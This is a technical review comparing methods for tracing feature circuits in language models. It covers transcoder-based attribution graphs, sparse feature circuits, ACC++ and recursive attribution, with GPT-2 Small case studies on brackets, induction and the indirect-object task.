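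Without the error terms, the leaves no longer add up to the root's value in the actual run. If interpretable leaves and biases contribute 7 to a logit of 10 and errors contribute 3, the remaining graph can explain at most 7, unless pruning also removes negative contributions. The paper doesn't report the size of this gap, which would be useful to know and easy to compute, because each error term needs only one dot product with a gradient that the backward pass has already produced. The transcoders' reconstruction scores don't show it, since an error that makes up a quarter of the variance may have a large effect on the logit or almost none.

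Ameisen and colleagues keep error terms as nodes, which they name as one difference between their method and that of Ge et al. They also count pruned nodes as error, so a smaller graph gets a lower completeness score. In one failed attempt, they tried to trace the features behind Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so they couldn't find where the refusal came from. If they had deleted the error terms first, the graph would have been tidier, but it would not have shown how much was missing.

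A group that tried to explain complete runs of GPT-2 Small with circuits of SAE features ran into a similar limit. *Not explaining GPT-2 small forward passes with edge level* concludes that layer-by-layer approximations "cannot be strung together into fully explanatory circuits". The result is for ordinary SAEs, so it doesn't carry over directly to transcoders, but both kinds of dictionary leave an error at every layer.

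### Evaluating a circuit without intervention

Ge and colleagues present the leaf sum as a way to measure a circuit's causal effect without triggering backup behaviour. The calculation does avoid triggering backup behaviour, because it never runs the model with anything removed.

But the leaf sum describes only how the model produced its answer in one run, and doesn't show how backup heads would respond if other heads were removed. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the name mover heads, for example, backups made up for nearly all of the loss. A linear graph of the ordinary run could correctly credit the name movers with much of the answer, but a researcher who used that credit to predict the effect of knocking them out would expect a far larger drop than the one observed. Pruning could also remove the backup heads, since they may contribute little in the ordinary run.

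The theorem can't serve as evidence for a circuit either, because it is true by construction. The identity Srinivas and Fleuret proved applies to any ReLU network, including one with random weights. With error terms and biases included, the leaves would add up to the root even if the transcoders had learned features that the model doesn't use. It is more informative if interpretable features account for a high share of the total, but this shows only that the replacement produces the right number, and a different mechanism could produce the same number on this input.

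Wang and colleagues judged their circuit by three criteria, and *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* models its own tests on them. A circuit is faithful if it performs the task on its own as well as the whole model does, complete if it includes everything the model uses for the task, and minimal if it contains nothing unnecessary. The leaf sum comes closest to measuring faithfulness, but it is computed without running the circuit alone. To test whether a graph describes the original model correctly, researchers still have to change activations and see whether the effects match the graph's predictions. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat their graphs as hypotheses and check them with perturbation experiments, which bring back the altered activations and backup effects that Ge et al. set out to avoid.

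## What the GPT-2 graphs showed: brackets, induction and indirect objects

Ge and colleagues tried their method on three behaviours of GPT-2 Small, which were tracking brackets, repeating an earlier sequence, and the Mary and John task. For brackets and repetition, they explained a single feature inside the model and compared direct contributions by hand. For the Mary and John task, they started from the model's output and pruned the graph with hierarchical attribution.

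### Brackets

The attention output of layer 1 includes a feature that is active on tokens inside square brackets, and another for round brackets. Both are stronger inside nested brackets, so they behave roughly like counters of open brackets. The team examined the square-bracket feature on text with the pattern "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", where the digits mark positions. Its main support was a feature of the layer 0 MLP that represents an opening square bracket:

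| Position | Brackets open | Share of the activation from the opening-bracket feature |
|---|---|---|
| "1" | 1 | 104.1% |
| "2" | 2 | 102.6% |
| "3" | 1 (another has closed) | 314.2% |

On average, 83.8% of these contributions came through a single head, L1A.H1. A closing-bracket feature, also from the layer 0 MLP, suppresses the in-bracket feature through the same head.

The shares can exceed 100% because they are fractions of a net total. Suppose that at "3" the opening brackets add 3.14 and everything else, mainly the closing bracket, subtracts 2.14. The activation is then 1, and the opening brackets' share is 314%. The share is high because the closing bracket cancels most of what the opening brackets add, not because opening brackets matter three times as much at "3". At "1" and "2", no bracket has closed yet and tokens can't attend to later ones, so the small excess over 100% must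 come from other negative terms, such as the encoder bias.

L1A.H1 attends to opening and closing brackets whatever the current token is. The team traces this mainly to a constant bias in the head, which gives a high attention score to tokens with either bracket feature. Attention to an opening bracket is strongest just after it and then fades, so nearby brackets contribute more than distant ones. The feature is therefore not an exact counter, and in a long bracketed passage it would probably weaken even though the bracket is still open.

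A closing bracket also takes attention away from "[", because a head's attention weights add up to one. These percentages leave out that effect because, with frozen attention patterns, the contribution of "]" includes only what the head copies from it.

### Induction

Induction heads continue repeated sequences. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A occurs again, they raise the logit of B. This takes two attention layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head writes at B's position that the preceding token was A. When A occurs again, the induction head uses this information to attend to B's position and copies B.

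Ge and colleagues traced an example in the sentence "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM." At the second "Web", they found an active feature that raises the logits of single capital letters, here "M". They explained both what the model copies and why it attends to the right place:

- **Copying "M".** At the first "M", the feature L0M.88 supplies 35.0% of the induction feature's activation. Seven other features supply another 33.0%, and all of them indicate either "M" or a single capital letter. Most of this goes through L5A.H1.
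- **Attending to "M".** The pairs of features that add most to the attention score combine a "Web" feature at the second "Web" (L0M.1270 or L1M.23399) with a feature at the first "M" (L2A.14876 or L2A.17608) for "the previous token was Web".
- **Marking "M" as following "Web".** The previous-token features come mainly through L2A.H2. This head attends to the previous token because of layer 0 attention features that carry information about position.

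This agrees with earlier work by Wang and colleagues, who found that L2A.H2 is one of the two heads that attend most to the previous token in random text. The trace also shows what passes between the heads, in this case "M" and "the previous token was Web".

However, the explanation of the attention score is probably incomplete. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that L5A.H1 specializes in longer repeats. On random sequences, it gave the token to be copied less than 0.3 of its attention when only one preceding token matched, but over 0.7 when several did. They also took longer repeats in real text and replaced one of the matching tokens so that only the last one still matched. L5A.H1's attention to the token to be copied fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while that of L5A.H5, another induction head in the same layer,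 was still 0.43 after the replacement.

In the WebM sentence, "in" comes before "Web" both times, which provides the longer match that L5A.H1 seems to need for strong attention. But the feature pairs that Ge and colleagues describe match only "Web". Unless those features also depend on "in", their account implies that the head attends strongly after a one-token match, when it usually attends only weakly. A simple test would be to replace the second "in" with another word.

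### Two routes to "Mary"

For the Mary and John task, the team compared two prompts that differ only in the order of the first two names:

- John first: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to"
- Mary first: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to"

GPT-2 Small answers "Mary" to both. According to the traces, it gets there with much the same heads but different features:

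| Token | John first | Mary first |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | A "consecutive entity" feature marks a name that comes after "and" | A "center entity" feature marks the first mention of a person or thing that seems important |
| The token after the first "John" | "and" carries a feature for "the previous token was John" | "went" carries a feature for a pair of names with "and" between them |
| The second "John" | An induction feature retrieves "and" | An induction feature retrieves the information about the pair |
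| The final "to" | An association feature directs attention to the consecutive entity | An association feature directs attention to the center entity |

When John comes first, the induction feature at the second "John" indicates that "and" came after the earlier "John". Since "and" came after the repeated name, the other name must come after "and". The name mover heads therefore attend to the name with the consecutive entity feature and copy it. As a side effect, the induction feature also raises the logit of "and", although the next word is "gave".

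This can't work when Mary comes first, because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and no feature at "Mary" can depend on the "and" that follows. The center entity feature is less specific, and an important person from an earlier sentence could activate it too. Ge and colleagues find this reasonable, because such a person might also be a correct answer.

### Checking the heads

The team reports that the feature circuits are strongly consistent with the circuit of attention heads that Wang and colleagues had found by patching. It lists ten heads, seven of which have the same role in both circuits:

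| Role | In both circuits | Only in Ge and colleagues | Only in Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | L9A.H6, L9A.H9 | none | L10A.H0 |
| Steering attention away from the repeated name | L7A.H3, L8A.H10 | L7A.H6 | L7A.H9, L8A.H6 |
| Induction | L5A.H5, L6A.H9 | none | L5A.H8, L5A.H9 |
| Previous token | L2A.H2 | L3A.H2, L4A.H1 | L4A.H11 |

The three heads in the middle column aren't in the published circuit of 26 heads, though L4A.H1 may be a misprint for L4A.H11. Ten heads picked at random from GPT-2's 144 would include about two of the 26, so seven matches are far more than chance would produce.

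Heads missing from the Fudan list are weaker evidence against it, because the list covers only the heads the team considered pivotal. Some omissions also follow from the method. Hierarchical attribution removes features whose overall effect is negative, so it would tend to miss L10A.H7 and L11A.H10, which Wang and colleagues found to lower the logit of the correct name.

### How good is the evidence for two routes?

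The agreement on heads is little evidence for the more interesting claim, that the features differ with the order of the names. The evidence for that claim is one prompt of each kind. The researchers named the features by looking at what activates them, and GPT-4 wrote the description of the center entity feature. They did not switch any of these features off to see whether the answer changed. They call their interpretation "non-rigorous" and warn that their analysis is specific to certain inputs and may not generalize.

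The explanation also depends largely on the feature names. A feature that is active on the first name in any text would fit this prompt as well as one that tracks who is central to the story, which is what the name "center entity" suggests.

Patching experiments support part of the account. Wang and colleagues had found that the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name write information about which name it is and about its position. They replaced these heads' outputs with those from a prompt that had the first two names in the opposite order. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the wrong name now scored higher on average. The heads' output therefore depends on the order of the names and affects the model's answer. Wang and colleagues couldn't identify the position information, but they expected it to be mostly the distance between the two mentions of the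 name.

Kissane and colleagues found that the positional information GPT-2 uses in this task is mainly whether the repeated name first appeared before or after "and". They switched off the features of their layer 5 attention SAE one at a time, and three of them clearly lowered the logit difference. All three seemed to indicate a repeated name that had earlier appeared next to "and". To test this without relying on the SAE, they replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second mention of the name with outputs from altered prompts. When they changed all the names and added filler text in two places, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and", 93% of the logit difference remained, where 0% is the result of setting the outputs to zero. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", 43% remained.

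These results are good evidence for the "and" information at the second "John". They don't test the consecutive entity or center entity features at "Mary", or establish whether there are two mechanisms. A single mechanism could use one piece of information with two values, "before and" and "after and", and the features would still differ between the prompts.

### ACC++ and 3,000 prompts

Two years later, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) studied name order on a larger scale. It introduced ACC++, which traces a circuit from one ordinary run of the model, without a replacement model, dictionaries or a second prompt for comparison. ACC++ traces why heads attend where they do, while the Fudan method mainly traces what they copy.

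It starts from the score that a head computes for token $i$ attending to token $j$. A singular value decomposition splits the head's QK matrix into pairs of directions $u_k$ and $v_k$ with strengths $\sigma_k$:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_i^{\top}u_k)\,(v_k^{\top}x_j)$$

Each pair works like a channel. The score rises when token $i$ has a component along $u_k$ and token $j$ has a matching component along $v_k$. The method then proceeds as follows:

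1. Pick a head and a pair of tokens with a high attention weight.
2. Split the residual stream at token $i$ into the outputs of earlier components, and split each output along the directions $u_k$. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
3. Rank the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight, using integrated gradients.
4. Remove candidates from the top of the list, recalculating the softmax each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the explanation.
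5. Do the same for the attended side with the directions $v_k$, then repeat the procedure for the earlier heads that wrote the signals.

For this task, the threshold was 2.5 times the weight that each token would get if the head attended to all of them equally.

Recalculating the softmax addresses a weakness of the Fudan papers, which explain a single attention score but not how it compares with the scores of competing tokens. It also means that whether the method works "without patching" depends on how patching is defined. Step 4 removes parts of an activation and measures the effect, but only on one head's attention weights, and it never reruns the model. ACC++ can show that an MLP wrote a signal but doesn't trace what caused the MLP to write it.

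Franco and colleagues built 3,000 prompts from 15 wordings, 100 for each wording in each name order. They traced every prompt that the model answered correctly. In GPT-2 Small, the average graph for this task had 85 nodes and 154 edges, compared with 205 and 639 for an earlier version of the method. They grouped the circuits by how many combinations of edge and direction they shared.

The GPT-2 circuits split cleanly into two groups, one for each name order, with no clear subgroups for wording. Prompt types generally separated better when the comparison included directions as well as components. This fits the Fudan claim that the circuits largely share the same heads but differ in the information those heads exchange.

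The name mover L9A.H9 shows the difference most clearly. Franco and colleagues compared the most typical circuit from each group and found that the signals this head receives at the final "to" had a negative cosine similarity, so they point in partly opposite directions. A single mechanism whose signal simply changes sign could produce this result, but it should also reverse the signals on the attended names, and their similarity was close to zero. It would also leave the edges and directions the same, so the circuits wouldn't form separate groups. GPT-2 Small therefore seems to use partly different connections for the two orders, not just different values of the same signal.

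The descriptions of the signals agree with the Fudan account only when the repeated name comes first. In "Jack and Kelly", for example, four heads mark "Kelly" as the "second item in a parallel pair", which is almost the same as a consecutive entity. The agreement is probably independent, since Franco and colleagues don't cite the Fudan paper. L3A.H2, one of the heads missing from the published circuit, appears in this trace too, though not necessarily as a previous-token head. When the repeated name comes second, the signals are more generic, such as "structural or sequence-completing token". These are about as vague as a center entity but have a different meaning.

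These descriptions are less reliable than the grouping, which doesn't depend on them. A language model wrote them, and they cover only one typical prompt per group. In a larger automated test, a second language model judged whether each description fitted the contexts where its signal was strongest better than it fitted random contexts. In GPT-2 Small, 63% of 13,406 signals passed. The median accuracy was 0.70, compared with 0.50 for guessing and 0.76 for sparse autoencoder features in earlier work.

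Wang and colleagues found a single circuit that worked for both name orders, but this is weak evidence for a single mechanism because they mixed the two orders when they searched for it. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, show that a search on mixed prompts can return one circuit even when the tasks have separate ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found a circuit for addition and another for remembering which object is in which box, and neither could do the other's task. When they mixed the two sets of prompts, the usual procedure returned one circuit that recovered 92% of the model's performance on addition and 70% on the boxes.

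Rai and colleagues also compared variants of the Mary and John task, changing features such as the number of people or the sentence structure. They tested seven pairs of variants in GPT-2 Small. In six pairs, one variant's circuit worked on the other variant, but not the reverse. In the seventh, neither circuit worked on the other variant. A one-way result may only mean that one circuit contains the other, so these results modestly support the idea that the task has several mechanisms.

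The importance of name order varies between models. Franco and colleagues ran the same comparison on Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, and its circuits grouped by wording instead. The circuits of the larger Gemma-2 2B didn't group clearly by either. But when the team traced the multilingual model mGPT on prompts in four languages, its circuits grouped first by name order and then by language.

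## Comparison with other feature-circuit methods of 2024

Several groups were tracing circuits through dictionary features in the same months as the Fudan team. In March, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) estimated the effect of patching every feature in a small language model in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. In June, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* described in full a search for paths through transcoders, and Kissane and colleagues introduced recursive direct feature attribution, which traces features through attention layers. Like the Fudan team, these groups had to find ways to trace circuits through the MLPs and to cut a graph of thousands of features down to a readable size.

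### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues keep the original model and estimate the effect of patching each feature. They studied Pythia-70M, a six-layer language model, and trained SAEs on its attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream. During a run, they rewrite each of these activations as the sum of its features, a constant and the SAE's error term. This leaves the model's output unchanged but makes the features and errors steps in the computation, so one can overwrite them or take gradients with respect to them.

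The researcher supplies pairs of prompts and a metric $m$. In one example, the clean prompt is "The teacher", the patch prompt is "The teachers", and $m$ is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The quantity of interest is the indirect effect of a node $a$:

$$\mathrm{IE} = m\big(x_{clean}\,\big|\,\mathrm{do}(a = a_{patch})\big) - m(x_{clean})$$

This is the change in $m$ when $a$ takes its value from the second prompt and the rest of the model responds. Attribution patching estimated it well for most nodes, but gave estimates that were too small for the layer 0 MLP and the early residual stream. Marks and colleagues therefore use integrated gradients, which average the gradient over $N = 10$ points between the two values:

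$$\mathrm{IE} \approx \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\alpha} \nabla_a m\,\Big|_{\alpha a_{clean} + (1-\alpha)a_{patch}}\Big)^{\!\top}(a_{patch} - a_{clean})$$

They average the estimates over many prompt pairs and keep each node whose effect exceeds a threshold in absolute value. They score and prune edges similarly, and treat error terms like any other node.

The main experiment is on subject-verb agreement, in four sentence structures. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". To test a circuit $C$, they set everything outside it to its average value and compute

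$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\emptyset$ the model with every node ablated. Circuits of fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. In the reverse test, ablating only a few of the circuit's nodes destroyed the performance, compared with hundreds of neurons.

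These counts make the feature circuits look smaller than they are, because each error term counts as one node even though it is a whole vector. When the researchers removed the residual stream's error terms, the performance that a circuit could reach fell sharply. A worse dictionary also leaves more of the activation in its error term, so a circuit built from it may need fewer nodes to reach the same faithfulness. The measurement starts at layer 2, because nodes in earlier layers respond to particular words that may not occur in the test sentences. The "neurons" here are coordinates of the same activations that the SAEs read, including the residual stream, not just the hidden neurons of the MLPs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) later used the agreement tasks to compare several kinds of units and argued that neurons can give sparse circuits too.

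The circuits the researchers interpret are also smaller than the ones that score well on faithfulness. For agreement across a relative clause, they raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained. Some features in this circuit detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs, and others carry that information to the end of the clause. The circuit's faithfulness is 0.21, as the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, so it leaves about four fifths of the behaviour unexplained. Ge and colleagues give no faithfulness figure for the two Mary and John graphs they interpret, so it is hard to tell whether those graphs are more complete.

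A practical application gives better evidence that the features matter. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly in the training data. On a balanced set of biographies, the classifier got the profession right 61.9% of the time, while its answers matched gender 87.4% of the time. They found a circuit of 67 features, inspected them, and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy rose to 88.5%, and the match with gender fell to 54.0%, close to chance. After retraining, accuracy was 93.1%, about the same as a classifier trained on balanced data (93.0%).

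The experiment tests the choice of features and people's understanding of them, but not the edges, because switching off features requires only a list of them. Still, it tests a prediction about the original model that could have failed, and neither Fudan paper includes a comparable test.

### Paths through transcoders

The method in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* is the most similar to the Fudan graph. Both replace the MLPs of GPT-2 Small with transcoders, freeze the attention patterns and split each edge into an activation and a fixed weight. But Dunefsky and colleagues search for individual paths and make much more use of the fixed weights.

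The search carries a vector $g$ backwards through the model:

1. Start with the encoder vector of the feature to explain. Its dot product with the output of any earlier component is that component's contribution.
2. Keep only the most important contributors.
3. Compute a new vector for each one. For a transcoder feature with encoder $e$ and decoder $d$, the new vector is $(g^{\top}d)\,e$. For an attention head that moves information from token $s$ to token $t$, it is $A_{ts}\,(W_O W_V)^{\top} g$.
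4. Repeat from the new vectors, then merge the paths into one graph.

According to the paper, this amounts to multiplying each input by its gradient. Backpropagation through the same transcoders would therefore give a path the same score, and the method differs from hierarchical attribution mainly in how it prunes. If an upstream feature adds 0.3 to the root through each of five features that the algorithm has kept, hierarchical attribution adds these up to 1.5 before it applies the threshold. A search that follows only the largest contributors at each step may drop all five paths, because each is small by itself. But this search never has to consider the whole graph, and each path it returns is easy to follow.

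The fixed weights can help interpret a feature without running the model. The paper multiplies a feature's encoder vector by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary to get a "de-embedding", which lists how strongly each token would directly activate the feature. For one layer 0 feature, the top tokens included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are parts of European surnames, mainly Polish.

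Dunefsky and colleagues used de-embeddings in a series of blind case studies. They picked transcoder features in layer 8 at random and tried to work out what activates them using only the graph and the weights. They traced feature 355 back to layer 0 features for a semicolon at the current token, and for an opening bracket and a year at earlier tokens. A layer 6 feature received its strongest connections from features for surnames. They guessed that feature 355 responds to semicolons in citations. When they looked at the text, its strongest activations included the semicolon in "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

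Guessing what a feature represents before seeing it in context is a better check than interpreting it afterward, because a flawed method could easily have produced a wrong guess. Most of the studies also excluded information about which layer 0 features were active, since these nearly reveal the words of the prompt. But the studies cover only a few features, and they test whether the graph explains the transcoder's features, not whether the original MLP works the same way.

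A second experiment compares transcoder features with the MLP's neurons. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 Small should continue with a number above 37. Earlier work had traced this ability largely to the layer 10 MLP. On 100 such prompts, Dunefsky and colleagues ranked the transcoder's features and the MLP's neurons by how much their activations varied, then set all but the top $k$ to zero. When they kept fewer than 24 features or neurons, the features preserved the behaviour better. Adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance because it raised the scores of all years about equally. Even the full transcoder didn't match the original MLP.

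The paper also extends the comparison of transcoders and SAEs to larger models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The transcoders were as good as the SAEs or better at each level of sparsity, and their lead seemed to grow with model size, but the researchers had tuned the learning rate only for transcoders. In a blind rating of 50 features of each kind, they found 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable, a difference too small to matter.

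*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) uses the path search to build a separate graph for each step of a model's written reasoning.

### Recursive direct feature attribution

Kissane and colleagues trace features through attention layers only. They trained SAEs on the combined outputs of the heads in each layer of GPT-2 Small, just before the matrix $W_O$, and combined them with existing SAEs for the residual stream. With attention patterns and LayerNorm scales frozen, a trace works as follows:

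1. Choose an active attention feature and split its activation among the tokens that the heads attended to.
2. At one of these tokens, split the contribution among the features of the residual stream and an error term.
3. Split one of those features among the earlier layers that contributed to it.
4. If one of these is an attention layer, split its output into attention features, choose one and start again.

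In their first step, Kissane and colleagues split an attention feature in essentially the same way as the Fudan team did in February, and they acknowledge the similarity. Their method has no equivalent of Approximate Direct Contribution, so a trace stops whenever it reaches an MLP.

One of their examples shows a drawback of this approach. In "So Dave is a really good friend isn't", they traced the most active layer 10 attention feature at the last token. The token "is" contributed 0.52 to this feature, and "Dave" only 0.11. The trace led from "is" to a layer 2 attention feature for tokens that follow "Dave". The model had apparently copied information about Dave to "is" and later retrieved it. But the error term at "is" contributed 0.13, more than any single feature. The layer 5 MLP also contributed more to the residual feature they followed (3.1) than the layer 2 attention did (2.6), so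 the trace couldn't continue through the largest contribution.

The paper's main evidence comes from interventions on the Mary and John task, not from the tracing tool. Besides replacing "and" with "alongside", the researchers tried five other words or marks, which left between 29% ("including") and 68% ("plus") of the logit difference.

Kissane and colleagues also split the attention score for the second name into contributions from pairs of features. Eight pairs explained 62% of the variance in this score over 100 prompts, while all the pairs with an error term explained about 15%. The same kinds of pairs raised attention to the second name when it was the right answer and lowered it when it was the repeated name. Kissane and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-2 uses slightly different algorithms for the two name orders, which supports the account Ge and colleagues gave from two prompts.

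### The four methods side by side

| | Ge and colleagues: hierarchical attribution | Marks and colleagues: sparse feature circuits | Dunefsky and colleagues: transcoder paths | Kissane and colleagues: recursive attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionaries | transcoders for MLPs, SAEs for attention outputs and embeddings | SAEs for attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream | transcoders for MLPs | SAEs for attention outputs and the residual stream |
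| MLP | a transcoder replaces it | original MLP, approximated with gradients | a transcoder replaces it | the trace stops there |
| Attention | frozen patterns; separate analysis of scores | gradients pass through the patterns too | frozen patterns; heads are nodes | frozen patterns; separate analysis of scores |
| Baseline or contrast | none | a second prompt, or zero | none | none |
| Pruning rule | drop nodes below a threshold during the backward pass | drop nodes and edges below a threshold afterwards | follow the most important contributors at each step | the researcher chooses what to follow |
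| Negative effects | dropped, however large | kept if large | contributions have signs; the search keeps the "most important" | shown with their sign |
| Error terms | removed | kept as nodes | left out | shown, but not traced |
| Scope | one prompt | usually an average over a task | one prompt, plus weights that hold for all prompts | one prompt |
| Test of faithfulness | sum of the leaves | ablation of everything outside the circuit | blind case studies; ablation within one MLP | separate interventions on one task |

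### Dividing the credit at one neuron

The methods can disagree even about a single neuron. Take an AND gate, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, with $a = b = 1$ and therefore an output of 1:

| Method | Credit to $a$ | Credit to $b$ | Credit to the bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching each input to zero | 1 | 1 | none | 2 |
| Fixed gate | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | none | 1 |

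When a result needs both inputs, patching gives each one full credit, so the credits add up to 2. With the gate fixed, the credits add up to the output only if the bias's negative credit is included.

Integrated gradients raises both inputs together from 0 to 1, so $a = b = \alpha$ and the neuron's input is $2\alpha - 1$. The neuron is off for the first half of the path and on for the second, so the gradient with respect to $a$ is 0 and then 1. Its average, 0.5, is the credit for $a$. The credits always add up to the difference between the outputs at the two ends, here 1, and the bias gets no credit because it never changes. With the ten points that Marks and colleagues use, the neuron is on at only four (0.6 to 0.9), so their estimate would be 0.4 instead of 0.5.

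These answers are all correct, but they address different questions, and using a transcoder doesn't remove the choice between them. A transcoder feature with these weights would also receive credits of 1, 1 and −1, because its ReLU is also a gate. The attribution is exact in that it gives the correct sum, but another exact method could divide the same output in half.

Integrated gradients have a clearer advantage for the OR gate from the Othello work. As both inputs rise from 0 to 1, the neuron inside the gate is on for the first half and off for the second, so each input gets an attribution of 0.5. He and colleagues conclude that patching can't identify both inputs, but integrated gradients can, and they don't need a corrupted run.

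This works only if the inputs move together. If $a$ moves from 0 to 1 while $b$ stays at 1, integrated gradients give the same result as patching, which is 1 for the AND gate and 0 for the OR gate. Marks and colleagues can move nodes in the same pass only when none depends on another. Two features from the same dictionary at the same token meet this condition, but a head in layer 9 and its backup in layer 10 don't, so the method could still miss redundancy between layers.

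### Differences of substance

Ge and colleagues say that their method, unlike that of Marks and colleagues, attributes without linear approximation. This is true, but their graph belongs to a substitute for the model, so the attribution is exact only within that substitute, whereas Marks and colleagues approximate attribution in the original model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* likewise notes that transcoders simplify attribution within the substitute, while the usefulness of that attribution depends on how good the substitute is.

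If an estimate of a patching effect looks doubtful, the researcher can patch that node and measure the real effect. Marks and colleagues did this for a sample of 30 inputs and found where attribution patching was inaccurate. If a transcoder misses part of what an MLP does, the graph will miss it too, and the researcher needs a better transcoder. Attribution patching is therefore safer for checking a few important features. The advantage of transcoders is that the weights between their features are fixed across prompts, whereas a patching effect on one prompt doesn't show how two features are connected on others.

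The methods also differ in how they treat attention. Marks and colleagues let the gradient pass through the attention patterns, so a feature that only redirects attention can get credit. The other three methods freeze the patterns, so such a feature gets no credit in the main graph. This matters in the Mary and John task, where much of the computation directs attention to the right name. Ge and colleagues recover some of these effects by tracing important attention scores separately, but the leaf sum doesn't include these traces.

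A circuit found by contrasting two prompts contains only features whose activations differ between them, because a feature with the same activation in both has no effect by definition. In the Mary and John task, a feature that predicts "some name comes next" would be absent from this circuit, although it could look important in a graph for the logit of "Mary" alone. Someone also has to construct the contrast, which is easy for singular and plural subjects but harder for an arbitrary piece of text.

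Averaging over a task has a similar trade-off. It removes effects specific to a single prompt, which the Fudan method can't do. But if the model uses different features for different prompts, as the two name orders suggest it does, the average mixes them into one circuit.

Ablating everything outside a circuit tests whether the circuit can do the task in the real model, while the leaf sum only accounts for the output of one run. A circuit could pass either test of faithfulness and fail the other, so 80% faithfulness isn't comparable to 80% logit recovery.

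### Differences of presentation

Other contrasts between the papers come mostly from their vocabulary. When Marks and colleagues have only one prompt, they estimate the effect of setting a node to zero. With attribution patching, the estimate is

$$\nabla_a m \cdot (0 - a) = -\,a\,\nabla_a m$$

Apart from the sign, this is the same formula as the attribution score of Ge and colleagues with the metric $m$ as the root, but applied to a different graph. Integrated gradients would add nothing in their graph, because the gates stay fixed and the gradient is the same at every point.

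Working "without patching" is also less of a difference between the methods than it seems. Despite its name, plain attribution patching does not overwrite any activations to find a circuit, though integrated gradients do evaluate the model at artificial values between those of the two prompts. The clearest difference is that Marks and colleagues also intervene on the model afterwards to test what they found.

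Hierarchical attribution, the path search and recursive attribution all prune during the trace. The path search assigns no credit through a contributor it has already dropped, and a researcher using recursive attribution does the same by hand. Hierarchical attribution is more systematic than the other two because it automates this pruning for the whole graph and adds up all the surviving routes.

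### Measured and argued comparisons

Each group compared its method with some baseline, but rarely with another group's method. Ge and colleagues compared hierarchical attribution with standard attribution on 20 prompts, and they describe the standard version as the approach of most earlier work, including that of Marks and colleagues. However, they ran both versions on their own linear graph, without contrasting prompts, integrated gradients or error terms, so the result provides little evidence about sparse feature circuits as Marks and colleagues built them.

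Marks and colleagues compared features with neurons, and compared their estimates of effects with the results of actual patching. Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoders with SAEs and neurons, but they only argued, without testing it, that patching and gradients can't give connections that hold across inputs. Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't show that transcoder circuits are more faithful on any given prompt.

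No study seems to have compared hierarchical attribution with any of these three methods on the same benchmark. *MIB* (2025), which compares ways of finding circuits on a common set of models and tasks, found that attribution methods and methods that learn a mask over the network did best. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that a version of integrated gradients had the best average score on that benchmark. This gives some support to Marks and colleagues' choice of integrated gradients over plain gradients, although a ranking for one kind of node or edge may not hold for dictionary features.

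A fair comparison would also require choosing how to score the circuits. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, warns that the ranking of methods can reverse depending on whether the rest of the model is replaced with zeros, averages or values from other prompts. It therefore reports several checks instead of a single number. Hierarchical attribution would need the same ablation tests as the other methods, since a leaf sum is available only for a linear graph.

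The closest test so far is *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026), which compares ways of selecting features from transcoders whose features can write to several later layers. Ablating one feature at a time worked badly because most features had no measurable effect alone. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B did, so the method ranked the rest at random. Gradient-based methods, including one that uses frozen gates like the Fudan team's, kept improving as circuits grew beyond that size, and they gave nearly the same results for circuits of 400 or more features. The choice among them therefore matters most for circuits of up to about 200 features, the size the paper describes as readable for people.

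## 2025 and 2026: extending the graph through attention

In March 2025, Anthropic applied linear graphs to much larger models, including the commercial Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graph of Ameisen and colleagues shares much of its design with the May 2024 graph. Transcoders replace the MLPs, attention patterns and normalisation scales stay fixed at their observed values, and the features active on one prompt become nodes with linear edges between them. Ameisen and colleagues cite Ge and colleagues but describe the core logic of their graph as "essentially the same" as that of Dunefsky and colleagues, so the resemblance does not prove that the design came from Fudan.

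### Cross-layer transcoders

The main change is in the dictionary. An ordinary transcoder feature writes only to the output of the MLP it imitates. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

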